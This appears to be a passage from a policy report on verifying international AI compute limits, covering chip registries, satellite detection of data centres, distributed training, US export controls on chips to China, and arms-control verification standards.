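More efficient algorithms would make violations harder to find. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, as in the earlier example, a run that takes 32,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in a year and 3,600 in two. With 3,600 chips, it would draw less than 4 MW, well below what satellites reliably detect. Governments could lower the limit to keep up, but they would then have many more sites to watch. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as limits drop, because small data centres look like ordinary buildings. Tracking new chips from the few factories that make them should work for longer. Every year without a registry adds to the stock of untracked chips, which is a good reason to start one early.

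A developer could also spread one training run over many small sites. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, using ordinary internet connections. Ansari reports that in one project the computers exchanged updates only every 38 minutes. Those models are far smaller than frontier models, and it is unclear whether the method can scale to match them. If it can, a developer could hide 32,000 chips in 32 buildings that each draw 1 MW. It would still have to obtain the chips, so a registry of chips would remain useful even if satellites could no longer identify the sites.

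Limits on training also do not cover the computing that a developer uses afterwards to answer questions or run thousands of agents. To limit that computing, governments would have to monitor the chips that serve customers as well as those used for training, which would raise much greater privacy concerns.

### Export controls

Export controls are the only hardware controls that governments now enforce on a large scale. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that licensing records, released by a House committee chairman on 19 November 2026, show the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May. At the speed assumed above, that is enough for about 27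 simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP. The approved buyers included Tencent and Alibaba, both now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China.

Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives companies based in China, Russia, Iran or certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than ten years on 750 chips, so the rule covers projects far smaller than frontier training.

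National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if a data centre starts renting them to such companies. Data centres that already do so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Exporters must keep records of how a data centre checks who owns its customers. Enforcement therefore relies heavily on companies' own records, as it does in much of frontier AI law.

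Enforcement can be slow, as the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, shows. Commerce Department agents investigated the company for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, according to a New York Times report that Lau and colleagues summarise. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure, and it put Megaspeed and six other companies on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026. Avellar and Grunewald blame many of the agency's wider difficulties on its small budget and outdated technology, and doubt that the $450 million the administration has requested for 2027 would fully solve them.

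Congress may tighten the controls through the annual defence bill. As of 1 December, lawmakers were still circulating possible chip provisions, and House leaders of both parties supported adding some. One, from the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently bar China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely, according to Lau and colleagues. Another, from the Chip Security Act as introduced in 2025, would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location.

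### Do the controls help or hinder an agreement?

Enforcing export controls lets governments practice verification. Officials who learn to check a chip's location in Malaysia could use the same method under a treaty, and Avellar and Grunewald recommend treating the controls as a test of such verification. The controls also give the United States something to offer, since China might accept inspectors in return for chips it cannot otherwise buy. Baker and colleagues suggest that officials could replace sweeping bans with narrower rules if they could verify how a buyer uses its chips.

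But the controls also give Chinese companies reasons to hide their chips and to build their own. Even an honest registry would omit smuggled chips, and the United States could not control chips made in China. Ansari cites a game-theory study which found that very strict controls can speed up a rival's own chip development, while lax ones are easy to evade.

On balance, controls would help an agreement more if Washington were willing to relax them in exchange for verification. A permanent ban in law would make that much harder to offer, because Congress would have to change the law before the president could promise this.

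### How much certainty is enough?

Harack and colleagues point out that no arms control agreement has been perfectly verifiable. Governments have accepted very different levels of certainty. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile launchers and relied on their own satellites to count them. The Biological Weapons Convention of the same year had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining.

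The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 was much stricter. It banned a whole class of missiles, and each country stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. Even so, banned missiles were hard to tell from very similar permitted ones. Inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of building a banned missile, which Russia denied, and left the treaty in 2019.

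In 1988, the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze said he considered verification effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation early enough to deny the other side any benefit from it. The International Atomic Energy Agency has used a similar standard. Its traditional goal is to detect within about a month if enough separated plutonium for one bomb goes missing, because a country might need only weeks to turn it into a weapon.

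Inspectors need to detect a violation involving a frontier model before the training run ends. After that, the developer can copy the weights to other sites, and closing the data centre no longer removes the danger. Suppose inspectors visit every 30 days during a 90-day run, with the last visit just before it ends, and have a 50 percent chance of noticing the violation on each visit. They have an 88 percent chance of finding it before the run is complete. A method that always finds the violation but takes four months would find it only after the run had ended.

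Small violations matter less if governments set the limit well below the level they consider dangerous. If they think the danger begins at 10^26 FLOP and set the limit at 10^25, a developer that exceeds the limit by 50% has broken the agreement but has not yet built a dangerous model, so the other country has time to object. But at the rate of algorithmic improvement given above, that tenfold margin would disappear in about two years.

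The United States and China could therefore start with a modest agreement before the advanced methods are ready. They could declare every data centre above 10 MW, register new chips and admit inspectors every month. They would then have a good chance of catching a training run of 10^26 FLOP in time if it took place at a single large site, but a much poorer chance if the developer spread it across many small ones.
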